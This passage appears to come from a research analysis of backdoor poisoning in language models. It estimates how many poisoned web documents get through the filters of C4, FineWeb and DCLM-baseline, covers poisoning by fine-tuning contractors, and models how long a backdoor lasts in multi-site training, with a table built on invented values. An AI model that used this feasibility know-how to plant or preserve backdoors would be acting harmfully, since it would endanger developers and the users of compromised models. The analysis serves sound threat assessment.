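Filtering can make the count much smaller, but how much depends on the filters. In the same study, 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed the filters of C4, an older web dataset. FineWeb's filters passed 13.0%, and those of DCLM-baseline, another public dataset, passed 0.1%. To get 250 such documents through, an attacker would need about 500 in the crawl with C4's filters and about 250,000 with DCLM-baseline's.

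The strictest filters may have removed poisoned pages without recognising them as poison, since DCLM-baseline's filters passed only 0.2% of a sample of ordinary web pages. If a filter removes poisoned and clean pages at similar rates, it lowers the number of poisoned documents but leaves their share of the corpus about the same. Such a filter helps the developer if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, but hardly at all if it depends on their share.

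The researchers also ran text from three published poisoning attacks, including Rando and Tramèr's jailbreak backdoor, through the filters. The poisoned texts and their clean originals survived at rates that differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. Graf and colleagues found a similarly small difference for comments, with 5.5% of pages passing after they inserted poison and 7.2% passing with the original comments.

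Code passed filtering even more easily. A public set of code filters passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although about two-thirds of the Poison Fountain samples contained errors. These filters check a program's form rather than what it does, which matters for backdoors like the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents*. The test assumes, however, that the attacker has already gotten the code into public repositories.

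Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed poison meant to produce gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims they planted. The best evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training at a low dose comes from the gibberish backdoor, so the results that most favour a web attacker may not apply to developers who rewrite their data.

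### Why an equal count is not equal strength

Even an outsider who got 235,000 poisoned documents into a corpus would probably not plant a backdoor as firmly as the researchers did. In the Llama replication, about half of the 160 examples used for each update contained the trigger. Hu and colleagues used a 0.1% dose, at which a poisoned document of 200 tokens appeared about once every 200,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a corpus with 250 poisoned documents, or about one every billion tokens.

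Dilution may matter less than these numbers suggest, since the amount of clean data had little effect on whether Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked. But clean training between poisoned documents could still leave a backdoor with a smaller margin, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

Timing puts real attackers at a larger disadvantage. In the replication, only the blue team's training followed insertion, whereas web poison has to survive the rest of pre-training and all later training. Many developers now add a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. This stage could weaken a backdoor planted through web comments but strengthen one planted through Wikipedia, if the developer favours Wikipedia.

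An attacker who poisons web text also can't adjust the training until the backdoor works. Researchers can measure ASR during insertion, then change the learning rate or run more steps. The attacker has to publish the poison and wait, possibly for months, for a model trained on it. Chance also matters more for the attacker, who gets only one run from each model that a developer trains. The same dose can produce very different ASRs, as it did in Hu and colleagues' repeated runs.

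Attackers can reduce this uncertainty by practising on small models, and Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can test their text against public filters. Web poison can also be strong. At a dose of 0.1%, the ordinary-text backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model survived all the clean training. It remains doubtful whether an outsider could supply that much poison, and Hu and colleagues didn't test lower doses of that trigger at the same model size.

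### Part of a fine-tuning set

A data contractor needs fewer examples because the fine-tuning set is much smaller. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of web poisoning. Their experiments needed 50 to 100 poisoned examples for a high attack success rate, and a single contractor could plausibly write that many.

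The Llama replication used 235,000 poisoned examples, more than the roughly 144,000 examples Hu and colleagues used for all of SFT. A contractor who wrote 1% of that SFT set would supply about 1,440 examples. That is eight times the largest dose in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, where clean DPO removed the backdoor completely, but about a fifth of the poisoned examples the replication's models had been trained on by their earliest checkpoint.

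We therefore don't know how long a backdoor planted with one or two thousand fine-tuning examples would last, although this is the range that matters most for this attacker. The answer would also depend on whether anyone reviews the fine-tuning data. A reviewer should notice poisoned examples that make a model comply with harmful requests, but might miss a subtle flaw in a piece of code.

### Tampered updates in multi-site training

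In multi-site training, also called federated learning, several sites train copies of a model on their own data. Each sends its weight changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the updated model for another round. A malicious site can train on any number of poisoned examples, any number of times. The coordinator receives only the weight changes, so the number of examples is a poor measure of dose. A better measure is the number of rounds the attacker joins and the attacker's share of each combined update.

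A simple model shows how these interact. Let w be the attacker's share of the average. Suppose that the attacker's update alone would raise the backdoor's margin by a in one round, and that the other sites' combined update alone would lower it by d. If these effects simply add up, then after R rounds

$$m_R = m_0 + R\,\bigl[\,w a - (1-w)\,d\,\bigr]$$

When the attacker stops, the margin falls by d each round, so ASR drops below 50% after about m_R/d more rounds. The table uses invented values, with a starting margin of −10, a = 5, d = 0.1 and 40 rounds under attack.

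| Attacker's share (illustrative) | Margin after 40 rounds | Rounds until ASR falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −12.0 | Never reaches 50% |
| 5% | −3.8 | Never reaches 50% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 64 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 268 |

A small share has no effect here, because the honest sites undo the attacker's work faster than it builds up. Above that level, the backdoor's lifetime increases quickly with the share. A coordinator that limits the size of each site's update effectively limits a. An attacker who takes part in only some rounds also has fewer chances to raise the margin.

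The steady decline in this model may be unrealistic. When Souly and colleagues trained a backdoored Pythia model on clean text, ASR fell more and more slowly. With that pattern, a backdoor would last longer than the table suggests. But they and the other researchers whose experiments appear in earlier sections trained at a single site, so their results can't establish how long a backdoor lasts in multi-site training after the attacker leaves. Tests of that would need to count rounds from the attacker's last update and vary both the attacker's share and the length of the attack.

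### Outsiders and insiders

The durable model organisms probably exaggerate the danger from web authors, who could not plant a backdoor so firmly. Researchers trained the organisms on a very high concentration of poisoned examples, late in training, and could check the result. Neither Wikipedia nor web comments offer a convincing way to poison 0.1% of a large corpus, and the deliberate poison that Common Crawl is known to have stored amounts to far less than that. Lower doses may be achievable, but at those doses there is good evidence of survival only for backdoors that produce gibberish.

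The other reading is that the model organisms fairly represent an attacker who controls a whole training stage. Such an attacker could easily produce 235,000 triggered examples, since the replication's researchers generated theirs automatically. Zhang and colleagues doubted that attackers would have access between pre-training and safety training. That doubt is fair for an outsider attacking a company's private pipeline, but a model publisher has this access whenever another developer downloads the weights and applies safety training.

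An insider who controls the final training stage wouldn't need a persistent backdoor, since no training follows. Persistence matters most when one person plants the backdoor and someone else trains the model afterwards, as when a developer builds on downloaded weights. That developer can't know how strongly a backdoor was planted, so safety training that removes only weak backdoors offers little assurance.
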